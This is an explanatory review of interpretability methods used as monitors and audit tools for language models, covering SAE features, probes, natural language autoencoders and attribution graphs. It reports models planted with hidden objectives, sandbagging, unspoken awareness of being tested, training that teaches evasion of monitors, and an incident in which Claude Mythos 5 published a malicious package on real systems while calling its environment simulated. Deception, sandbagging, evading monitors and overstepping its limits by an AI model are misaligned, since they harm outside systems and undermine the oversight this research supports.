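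One known cause of missed cases is absorption. An SAE is trained to use few features at once, so when its "algebra" feature is active, it can leave "mathematics" inactive. Someone monitoring the mathematics feature would then miss algebra, even though the model may represent both. A cyberattack feature could miss a particular kind of attack in the same way, and its top examples would not show this. Tian and colleagues found that larger SAEs, which have more of these specific features, had lower average sensitivity.

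Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, identified another reason a feature can drop out in TopK SAEs, which keep only the *k* highest-scoring features for each activation. Suppose *k* is 2 and the three highest scores are 5.00, 3.02 and 3.00. The first two features are active. If someone rewords the sentence and the last two scores become 3.01 and 3.03, the third feature replaces the second, even though the second feature's score has hardly changed.

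Researchers reworded texts without changing their meaning and checked which features stayed active. In SAEs trained on GPT-2, features closest to the cut-off dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. Rare features were affected most. When *k* rose from 32 to 128, their average sensitivity fell from 0.645 to 0.497, even though the SAE reconstructed activations more accurately. A new training method raised the sensitivity of rare features by about 9 percentage points. Some of the losses may be harmless, since a feature that tracks a particular word should drop out when someone replaces that word.

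"Rare" in this study means active on 0.5% to 5% of the text. Misuse that occurs once in 10,000 requests is at least 50 times rarer, and nobody knows how much worse features would be at detecting it. A developer could presumably avoid the cut-off problem by reading the feature's score before the SAE discards low scores. This would not help with absorption, or if training never made the feature respond to the French phrase.

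### Reliable detection with a weaker causal effect

A feature that stays active on new inputs may not do the same job there. Munigety tested activity and function separately in GPT-2 small, using the indirect-object task that Gao used as a benchmark for circuits, in which the model has to identify that John gave the drink to Mary. Munigety trained an SAE on activations from the last word of 2,000 prompts built from 16 names. For every name, the SAE had a feature that was strongly active when the name was the right answer and much weaker when it was the name to avoid.

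He then reworded the prompts to resemble "After Mary and John arrived at the shop, it was John who handed a drink to". The ten clearest name features stayed active, with average strengths between 27 and 44, compared with 28 to 52 before. But ablating a name's feature now cut the right answer's lead over the other name by an average of 0.42, down from 0.89 with the original wording. The effect fell from 0.85 to 0.08 for the "Sid" feature, and only from 0.92 to 0.74 for the "Mary" feature.

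The known circuit changed much less. To test it, Munigety ran the model on two prompts that differed only in the names and copied one attention head's output from the first run into the second. Copying only the most important head's output restored 102% of the preference for the first prompt's answer with the original wording and 96% with the new wording. Knowing the circuit would therefore have been a better guide to what drives the answer on unfamiliar prompts than knowing only the features.

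The size of the drop in effect is uncertain, because two earlier measurements of the ten features on the original wording gave average effects of about 0.65 and 0.67. From those values, the drop to 0.42 is about a third instead of a half. The test also covers only one task in a small model with a small SAE, and it checks whether a few heads still matter, not whether the whole circuit works the same way. Even so, the features' activity fell by only 10–20%, so it was a poor guide to how much of their effect remained.

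Redundancy would explain this. When Munigety ablated 15 name features at once, GPT-2 still answered 98% of the original prompts correctly, so it must have other ways of reaching the answer. If it relies more on those for the reworded prompts, the features could stay active but lose much of their influence. He did not test this explanation. Redundancy also matters for monitoring, because a feature may be inactive when the model produces the behaviour by another route.

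The features still worked well as alarms on the reworded prompts. Their AUC stayed at 1.00, but the false alarm rate rose from about 1% to 4%, which in the example with a million requests would mean 40,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. The test was also easy, because the negative examples did not contain the monitored name at all. A short hand-written rule that picks whichever name appears only once caught every case with no false alarms. Munigety wrote the rule for these sentence patterns, which gave it an advantage, but it needed no access to the model's activations.

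Detection failed on new names. GPT-2 answered correctly for eight names that were not in the SAE's training prompts, including Anna and Peter, but three features outside the original ten responded most strongly to them. Monitoring only the original ten would have missed those responses.

Munigety also estimates that a feature-based monitor could save a customer-service company 99.1% of the cost of replies addressed to the wrong person. The estimate doesn't follow from the experiment, because the features detect which name the model is treating as the answer, and the calculation counts this as detecting a mistaken answer. GPT-2 made no mistakes on the unaltered test prompts, so the experiment could hardly have measured how well the features detect mistakes. A high score alone doesn't show that a monitor detects what the developer cares about, since it may be detecting something closely related.

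### Monitors for models in use

A probe takes very little compute to run because the model has already computed the activations, so a company can apply one to every request. Google has done this with Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes meant to catch people misusing the model for cyberattacks. Existing designs often failed on inputs much longer than the training examples.

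A monitor that averages a probe's readings over a text can miss harmful content in a long document. Suppose the probe reads 2.0 on each of 50 harmful words and 0 on every other word. A 100-word request containing those 50 words scores 1.0, but a 10,000-word document containing them scores 0.01. Using the highest reading instead of the average avoids this problem but gives long documents more chances to cause a false alarm. If each harmless word has a one in 100,000 chance of setting off the monitor, about 10% of harmless 10,000-word documents will do so.

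Kramár and colleagues found that new probe designs helped with long inputs, but handling other changes in the inputs also required more varied training data. Having a probe screen the requests and a prompted language model examine some of them gave the best results for the cost. These improvements all came from testing the probes on realistic inputs, and none required knowing the circuit.

Further training may make a probe unreliable, because its weights were fitted to the activations of one version of the model. The direction Heidari and colleagues studied barely moved during the later stages of post-training, which suggests that some probes could still work after an update. But a developer can check this only by testing the probe again, and sometimes by refitting it. Training can also make models evade monitoring, and according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*,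 even training data that describes monitors of written reasoning can have this effect.

### Testing a deception detector

Retesting a monitor requires examples with known answers. People can usually tell whether a request is harmful by reading it. Deception is much harder to label, because a false statement is deceptive only if the model represents it as false and makes it to mislead. The model may instead be wrong, or playing a character at the user's request. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argued in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers don't yet have the examples they need, and that the proposed workarounds are valuable but not enough.

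Suppose a test contains 100 false answers that researchers have labelled deceptive, but 30 of them are honest mistakes. A perfect deception detector would flag only 70 and appear to miss the rest, while a detector of false statements would flag all 100 and appear perfect. A developer who relied on these scores would choose the wrong detector, and collecting more examples with the same labelling rule wouldn't help.

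DeepMind's team noted that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, had found that ordinary linear probes detected deception better than SAE-based ones. That comparison depends on the quality of the labels. For instance, if both probes were trained on examples of models that had been instructed to lie, the one that scored higher might be better at recognising the instructions rather than the deception.

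Features that an SAE finds without labels might have an advantage when some labels are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found some evidence for this in a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. They had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the vote differed from the label on 25% of them. On those sentences, one SAE feature for ungrammatical text matched the vote considerably more often than an ordinary probe trained on the original labels. But the feature's accuracy over all the sentences was about the same as the probe's, so it must have done worse on the others. Choosing the sentences where the labels were wrong also favours any detector that follows the labels less closely. The researchers could use other models to check which sentences were grammatical, but rereading a model's answer can't settle whether the model meant to deceive.

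Researchers can label deception more reliably by training a model to deceive on chosen subjects, because they then know when it is deceiving. But a detector that works on such a model may have learned to recognise the effects of that training, and could miss deception that arises in other ways. Knowing part of the mechanism could help. If researchers could show that a model retrieved the right answer and then suppressed it, they would have a reason independent of the detector to call the answer deceptive.

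Better labels will matter more as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey cited this trend in a December 2026 update as a reason for Anthropic's work on monitors that read activations directly. These monitors will probably be harder to evaluate than to build, because when a model hides something without writing anything down, a monitor that misses it gives the same result as one watching an honest model.

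## Does partial understanding help auditors find unexpected problems?

A developer who builds a monitor has already decided what it should detect, but an auditor, who examines a model for hidden or unintended behaviour, often doesn't know what to look for. The model might flatter its users, favour one country's interests or cheat on tests, and an auditor can't label examples of a problem without first thinking of it.

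An auditor can therefore use much rougher descriptions. Suppose 20 features have become more active since a model's last round of training, and their descriptions suggest 20 possible problems. The auditor spends an afternoon testing each one and finds two real problems, even though the other 18 descriptions were wrong. The desperation features were a small example of this, since only one of the candidates had any effect.

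The auditor in this example could test every suggestion in other ways, such as prompting the model, steering it or searching its training data. Without such tests, the auditor could not tell which two of the 20 suggestions were right. A bad suggestion can also distract the auditor from a better line of inquiry.

### The hidden-objective game

Researchers test whether a tool helps with discovery by playing auditing games, in which one team plants a problem in a model and others look for it without knowing what it is. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. They trained it on invented documents that described this behaviour, then trained it not to reveal what it was doing. The model developed dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking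 for tips, and the auditors had to find the one objective behind them all.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams found the motive. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the interpretability tools in these earlier experiments worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour back to the training data that caused it, so the teams' success doesn't show that they read the motive from the model's features. The DeepMind team likewise compared some solutions to a text search.

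A feature that points an auditor to the right documents is still useful, since a developer auditing its own model has the training data. But the documents that cause the problem might be extremely rare, or the problem might not come from any particular documents.

Marks and colleagues also used methods that need no access to activations. In one, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal things it has learned to hide when answering as the assistant. Such methods are not always enough. In a December 2025 game about sandbagging, in which models deliberately do badly on tests, auditors could not identify the sandbagging models from inputs and outputs alone.

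### Putting an activation into words

Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA), which it released in May 2026, is meant to help an auditor who has no training data to search. It turns an activation into a few lines of English. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe how it works:

1. Researchers run a text through the model they want to study and record its activation at one word, in a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
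2. A copy of the model, called the verbaliser, receives this activation in the place where it would normally receive a word. A fixed prompt asks it to describe the content, and it writes four or five short fragments.
3. A second copy, called the reconstructor, reads only the fragments and produces an activation.
4. The researchers measure the squared distance between the two activations. They train the reconstructor to make it smaller, and they reward the verbaliser for descriptions that help the reconstructor get close.

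Nobody has to supply the right description, which nobody knows, but the objective doesn't require the text to make sense to a person either. The two copies could develop a private code, or the verbaliser could quote the original passage. Training discourages both by first teaching the copies with summaries that Claude has written of the text leading up to each activation, then penalising the verbaliser for moving too far from that style.

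In Anthropic's NLAs, the reconstructions account for about 60–80% of the variation in the activations, but the missing part could contain exactly what an auditor needs. In the first section's example, the activation is (2, 1). If the average activation is (0, 0), a reconstructor that always gave the average would have a squared error of 2² + 1² = 5. One that gave (2, 0) would have an error of 1, so it would account for 1 − 1/5 = 80% of the variation even though the description had lost everything about the second entry.

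An NLA describes a whole activation, not a single feature, and its text doesn't show which direction corresponds to which claim. To test a claim by steering, an auditor must first construct a direction from the text. Anthropic did this with a couplet after the NLA text described Claude as planning to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered with the difference between the outputs. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

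*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) presents a language model that takes a single SAE feature's direction and writes an explanation of the feature, without being given any of the text on which it is active.

### What auditors have found with NLAs

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. NLA text suggested that the model was treating an English-speaking user as Russian, although nothing in the prompt indicated this. The researchers searched the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses. The rough description helped them decide where to look, and the data then confirmed the cause.

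Anthropic also returned to the hidden-objective game with an AI agent as the auditor and no access to the training data. The agent found the model's motive in 12–15% of attempts with NLAs and in less than 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. This is a large improvement, but the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. An auditor could run the agent many times, but would then have to pick out the right answer from a long list of mostly wrong ones.

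An auditor may also want to know what has changed between two versions of a model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied NLAs to the difference between the activations of an original model and those of a version trained to conceal a secret word. They recovered the word for most of the models they tested. They could also reuse an NLA on lightly retrained versions of its original model, although the reconstructions became noticeably worse for the largest model. Reuse avoids training a new NLA, which takes a lot of compute. Running one also takes a lot of compute, because it generates hundreds of words or word fragments for every activation it processes.

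### Invented details

One NLA description referred to phrases like "Wearing my white jacket" in a text that didn't contain them. An auditor can catch such a mistake by rereading the text, but can't check a claim about the model's plans this way. Anthropic therefore looks for themes instead of relying on single claims, and tries to confirm what it finds by independent methods. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) lists several possible causes of invented details, including the describing model's tendency, as a language model, to fill gaps with plausible details.

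Šekrst and Geld argue that the training can't be relied on to correct this, because a description only has to identify an activation, not explain it. They imagine a description with the claims that the state is active on words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim. Replacing the second with a false purpose would change the score only as much as the new wording changed the reconstruction.

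The evidence is mixed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that the autoencoders' descriptions become more informative during training. In one experiment, removing a true claim about the text from a description damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, so training rewards accuracy to some extent. But as Šekrst and Geld point out, the results were noisy, and the rate of invented claims did not fall as training went on. The experiment also did not cover claims about the model's own thinking, which are the claims auditors most need to trust.

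Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the gap between identifying an activation and describing it correctly. The study used the reconstructor of a publicly released natural language autoencoder to test which of two descriptions better matched an activation. In 320 comparisons, an activation's own description always matched better than the description of an activation from another conversation. In a harder test of 35 cases, the alternative was a fluent version of the same description with one claim made false. The original matched better only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected from guessing.

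The task might be even harder for people because, unlike the reconstructor, they can't compare each description with the real activation. The false claims were about the conversation, and claims about a model's intentions could be even less reliable. An auditor can reasonably use an NLA to learn what an activation is about, but shouldn't rely on a single detail of the text.

### Unspoken suspicion of tests

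Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, partly to look for evaluation awareness. Steering had cast doubt on Sonnet 4.5's perfect test score, but that model's text often mentioned that it might be in a test, so researchers could at least count the mentions. NLAs let researchers look for evaluation awareness that doesn't appear in a model's text.

In a test that gives Claude a chance to blackmail an engineer, some NLA descriptions read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although Claude had written nothing like this. On a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, NLA descriptions showed signs of awareness of being tested 16% of the time, though again Claude didn't mention it in writing. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and less than 1% in real conversations that users had agreed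 to share for training.

If the verbaliser often invented suspicions regardless of the text, the figure for real conversations should not have been so low. However, a coding test differs from an ordinary conversation in subject and format, which could also affect how often the verbaliser invents them.

The researchers therefore steered the model towards and away from awareness, and edited test prompts to make them more realistic. Each time, the awareness measured by the NLA moved in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld accept that the model has some internal state that tracks the difference between tests and real use. But they note that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would have moved in the same way. This matters because a model might behave differently than in real use if it concludes that it is in a test, but not if it merely represents the prompt as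 artificial.

According to Upstox, an Indian brokerage with a news site, Anthropic wrote in its report on Opus 4.6 that this kind of awareness was not preventing the company from learning about important alignment issues. Anthropic based this judgement on interpretability, improved tests and the model's behaviour in pilot use. NLAs could be used to estimate how common unspoken awareness was, but not to show how the model would have behaved without it.

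### Fifty-six models with planted secrets

The hidden-objective game involves one model and one secret, so its results may not apply to others. Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

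An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could chat with the model in every run. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The table gives some of the results.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Varied openings of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
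| Varied prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Varied opening words forced into the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of earlier automated safety tests | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best methods uses activations. They did better because a helper model wrote a wide range of inputs for each of them. When the agent had to write its own inputs, they did no better than ordinary chat. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The five tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

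SAEs did help with one behaviour, a tendency to criticise proposed AI laws. Among the models that were easiest to audit, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features. The features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy and noticed that the model was sceptical only about regulating AI. Rough descriptions of the features helped here by suggesting what to ask about. But the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs with two of the methods based on varied prompts, and in 14 with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations.

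The SAE features sometimes contained a good clue that the agent failed to use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected answers to the tests. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Other tools misled the agent. Models steered towards honesty often produced false confessions of misalignment, which the agent wasted time investigating.

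Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger investigator might have made better use of the features. The scoring also did not count nine wrong guesses against the agent, although a real auditor would have to test them, so it understates the work that poor suggestions create. Sheshadri and colleagues planted all the behaviours with narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than a problem that develops during ordinary training.

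### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

In four incidents, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic found the incidents by searching and reviewing transcripts, not through interpretability. Its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It examined the models' activations only afterwards, to find out why they had acted as they did.

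In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 was asked to hack a fictional company and published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, and in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic treated this as what the model believed. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on Claude's stated beliefs.

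Much of the evidence for this change came from the model's behaviour. The researchers showed the output of each of the model's actions, one at a time, to separate instances of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only 1% that way. The researchers also reran the moment before the model committed to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. In 88% of these reruns, up from about 11%, the model wrote that its target might be real, but it was about as likely to go ahead as before.

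The activations seemed to support the same conclusion. Of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, 44 had NLA text suggesting that the environment was real. For example, the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout for Stripe, a payment company, while the NLA text said that a real Stripe page had loaded. The researchers also used a simpler tool, the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

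These results could reflect doubts that the model did not write down. But a verbaliser is also a language model, and it can draw conclusions that the activation does not contain. Separate instances of Mythos 5 usually recognised the outputs as real when they saw them alone, so a verbaliser that received an activation about a Stripe page might have made the same judgement and added the word "real" itself.

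The researchers also looked for signs that the model was making excuses, and found them consistently in 103 of 2,430 answers in which it had called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. In one NLA description, the model was "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this might simply describe the text, because the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated.

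A second model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, provided a better comparison. It often said that it would not attack a real target and then carried on anyway, and 10 of 210 such answers showed the same signs of excuse-making. Anthropic found no reliable signs in answers where the model accepted that its target was real and stopped. The strength of this comparison depends on how many answers of that second kind there were. If there were only about 15, there would be a roughly even chance of finding no signs in any of them, even at the same rate of 10 in 210.

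One experiment on Mythos 5 counts against the most serious reading of the NLA text, which is that the model was certain all along that the internet was real but didn't say so. When the researchers added a line stating that a host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it. If the model had already been certain, the line should have changed little, unless it worked by removing an excuse for the upload. The results fit better with the model having unspoken doubts about whether the internet was real.

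Anthropic calls its evidence from the model's internals inconclusive on its own. It trusts the model's written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That preference is awkward here because the written reasoning was itself in doubt. The reasoning had even misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it could not.

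Šekrst and Geld's general complaint about NLAs applies here. Researchers can check a description of ordinary behaviour by other means, as they did with the mistranslated training data, but they have no record of what a model believed. An intervention could at least narrow the possibilities. Researchers could strengthen the state the NLA described as "real" when Mythos 5 committed to its plan, and see whether the model stops, as it did after reading a line of text that stated the truth.

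## What does tracing part of the circuit add?

Goel and colleagues could tell two "green" features apart once they had seen a few of each feature's links to later features, which are only a small piece of a circuit. Researchers who trace circuits in large models usually find more than that but less than the full circuit. Tracing takes far more effort than steering with a feature and measuring the result, and it is worthwhile only if the traced piece lets someone predict, change or guarantee something that they could not with the feature alone.

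### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues start by training a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates one of a model's processing blocks. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the activation at one layer but can contribute to the outputs of that layer's block and every later block. A property that several blocks represent can then appear as a single feature.

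To trace a prompt, the researchers take these steps:

1. They run the prompt through the original model, record where attention moved information, and hold that pattern fixed from then on.
2. They replace each processing block's output with the sum of what the active features contribute, plus an error node for the remainder.
3. Starting from the predicted word, they work backwards and calculate how much each feature, input word and error node contributed to each later feature and to the prediction. With attention fixed, the contributions to a feature simply add up to its input.
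4. They delete the nodes and links that have little influence on the prediction.

Suppose the predicted word gets 6 points of its score from feature X, 3 from feature Y and 1 from an error node. X gets half of its input from the words of the prompt and half from another error node, while Y gets all of its input from the words. The replacement score is the share of influence that runs from the words to the prediction through features alone, which here is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.6. Completeness is a more lenient measure that gives partial credit, based on how much of the input to each important node comes from something other than an error node.

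Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. Ameisen and colleagues can usually delete about nine-tenths of the nodes while losing about a fifth of the completeness. For one prompt, a graph of 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87 and a graph of 55 nodes had 0.70. Researchers also limit in advance how many features they trace from. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for instance, traces links only from the 7,500 most influential features.

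People then sort the surviving features into groups by hand, which sometimes shows what matters about a feature on a particular prompt. When a small research model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features were active on "Digital", each for different spellings and contexts of the word. All three linked to the same later features because all that mattered here was that the word begins with D, which no description of the three features would have singled out.

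### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also had a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

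Steering alone could show whether the answer depended on the Texas features, but the graph also predicted what would happen at the steps in between. Inhibiting the Dallas features should weaken the Texas features without affecting the features for saying a capital, and that is what happened. The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

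Some of this agreement was guaranteed, because the researchers hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer. The direct effects before that layer therefore have to match the graph. For this reason, the researchers trust the changes in the model's answers more than the changes in its features.

A second case, from Ameisen and colleagues, is the sum 36 + 59. Haiku computes the rough size of the answer and its last digit along separate paths. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The answer stayed about the right size, but its last digit became that of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, though, instead of the 92 expected from 6 + 6, so the account is still incomplete.

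The addition example also shows why the model needs intermediate features, such as one for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. No feature can detect "the answer is 5" directly from the two numbers, because its input would be a contribution from one number plus a contribution from the other. Its input on 1 + 4 plus its input on 2 + 3 would then equal its input on 1 + 3 plus its input on 2 + 4. If it were active on both sums that make 5, it would therefore also be active on at least one of the other two, which make 4 and 6.

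The researchers at first mislabelled that feature as standing for sums ending in 5, because such sums came next in the text of its top examples. They corrected the label by testing all 10,000 two-number problems to see which activated it. This check didn't require knowing the circuit, but it was possible only because arithmetic has so few cases.

### What the graph leaves out

Error nodes can leave a behavior entirely unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled capitals. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not tell what triggered the refusal. A safety researcher would most want a graph for unusual inputs like this, but a transcoder is likely to reproduce them worst.

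Fixing attention also prevents the graph from showing why the model attends to particular words. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but does not show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for the correct option but did not show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. The researchers call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

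The graphs also leave out inactive features unless someone adds them. In their work on hallucination, the researchers found that features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer. To explain an invented answer, one has to know why the "can't answer" features stayed inactive.

The match depends partly on the corrections. Without error nodes, and with attention running normally, the replacement model chose the same next word as the original model on about 50% of test prompts. That figure is for the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model, not for Haiku. The test excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with at least 80% confidence. Including the high-confidence prompts would probably have raised the figure.

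Even when the replacement's outputs match the original model's, it might compute them differently. Mechanistic faithfulness, the highest of the six levels that Shi and colleagues distinguish, requires the mechanisms to match too. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same small change in the original model and in the error-corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. A graph's estimates of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the results of real ablations. A graph therefore predicts nearby effects fairly well, but is much less reliable for effects many layers away.

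### How often a graph helps

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They found features for planned words in about half of the rhyming poems they studied. Either the transcoder missed these features in the other poems, or the model doesn't always plan.

The one-quarter figure is the researchers' judgement of their own work, and they did not try to answer the same questions with simpler methods. It is still the most useful single number about the method. An auditor who traced 20 suspicious answers might expect to learn something from about five, and from fewer if the prompts were unusual.

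Several groups have since improved parts of the method, though none of the results is a new estimate of how often it helps.

Attention has become easier to trace and explain in at least one small model, but only after researchers altered the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gave GPT-2 further training that removed most of its attention links. On ten graphs, 3.4 times fewer attention heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of linked words then accounted for 90% of the influence.

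*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups related features automatically to reduce hand labelling. It takes the graph as given, so it can't recover anything the graph omits.

The transcoders themselves have improved less clearly. On one example prompt in 2025, the cross-layer design had a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.37 for transcoders trained one layer at a time. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a much smaller advantage for its cross-layer design, 0.04 on the replacement score and 0.008 on completeness, using 100 prompts and the same number of active features. Another cross-layer design in that comparison did no better than the per-layer one. The 2025 and 2026 results come from different models and training methods, so they don't show that the early advantage was an accident.

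According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), transcoders imitate each block about as well as a reduced set of the model's own neurons does, but when all the blocks are replaced at once, the transcoders' next-word probabilities stray much further from the original model's. An intervention tested on the replacement model may therefore affect the original differently.

### When a transcoder takes a short cut

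In February 2026, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* raised a more basic objection, arguing that the design choice that makes graphs short also rewards a transcoder for skipping steps the model takes.

The researchers built a tiny network by hand, so they knew its circuit. It takes four inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each +1 or −1, and is meant to detect whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* also differs from *d*. The first layer has four neurons. One computes *a* − *b* − 1 and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so it outputs 1 when *a* is +1 and *b* is −1. The second outputs 1 when *a* is −1 and *b* is +1, and the other two do the same for *c* and *d*. The single neuron in the next layer adds the four outputs and subtracts 1. If both pairs differ, the result is 2 − 1 = 1, and if only one does, it is 0.

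They then trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. The per-layer version learned the two steps. The cross-layer version also reproduced every output perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. It had learned a lookup table in the first layer, with one feature for each of the four inputs that should give a positive answer, and others for the cases in which a pair matches. These features wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. Cutting the connection between the layers of the real network destroys the answer, so the graph is wrong about how the network works, and it would have no error nodes to indicate the problem.

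The preference comes from the training penalty on active features, which depends partly on the combined length of all the directions along which a feature writes. A feature that writes with length 1 to each of two layers has a combined length of √2, or about 1.4. Two features that each write with length 1 to one layer have a total length of 2. Training therefore favors skipping the intermediate feature whenever that doesn't make the reconstruction worse.

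Real models show signs of the same thing. In GPT-2, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all contributions in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers.

The researchers' main example is the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The per-layer graph contained features for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling". The features had the same effect on a licence the researchers had made up. The cross-layer graph contained no similar features and suggested that the model had simply memorised the text. A researcher who wanted to know how the model would complete an unfamiliar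 licence would get different predictions from the two graphs.

Nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma, and the researchers accept that the per-layer graph might be the misleading one. One commenter thought the example might show only that this transcoder had missed a feature. Another had tried the fix the researchers consider most promising, a separate penalty for each layer a feature writes to, and saw little difference in how features spread across the layers of a Qwen model.

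Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed the problem on a question about Copenhagen. Their per-layer graph showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other, but their cross-layer graph did not. They wrote that if the original model does this too, their cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful there. The toy network is stronger evidence of the problem because it shows that a graph can explain everything and still be wrong. Only an intervention on the original network would expose the mistake.

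### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

A researcher can avoid both error nodes and learned shortcuts by tracing the model's own neurons. People had assumed this would require tracing far too many neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reported that it doesn't, at least on a standard grammar task. The model has to choose the right verb form in sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have".

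The surprise came partly from a change in what counts as a neuron. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of a processing block's output, which are mixtures of the block's neurons. Arora and colleagues used the neurons before they were mixed, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller. They also estimated each neuron's influence with a newer method that needs one backward pass instead of ten. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons then preserved almost all of the model's preference for the right verb when every other neuron was fixed at its average, and removing those 200 eliminated almost all of that preference. Circuits built from SAE features were about the same size.

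Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas question. They traced 257 neurons and chose 23 of them with clear descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in a different model with a different method. Steering five of the groups changed the answer as expected, but steering the "state" group did not change the top answer.

One neuron was described as *the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals*. Changing its strength alone made the model name the state instead of the capital on most of 50 similar questions. Few people would have chosen to change this neuron based on its description, but it stood out in tracing, which ranks neurons by their influence on the answer.

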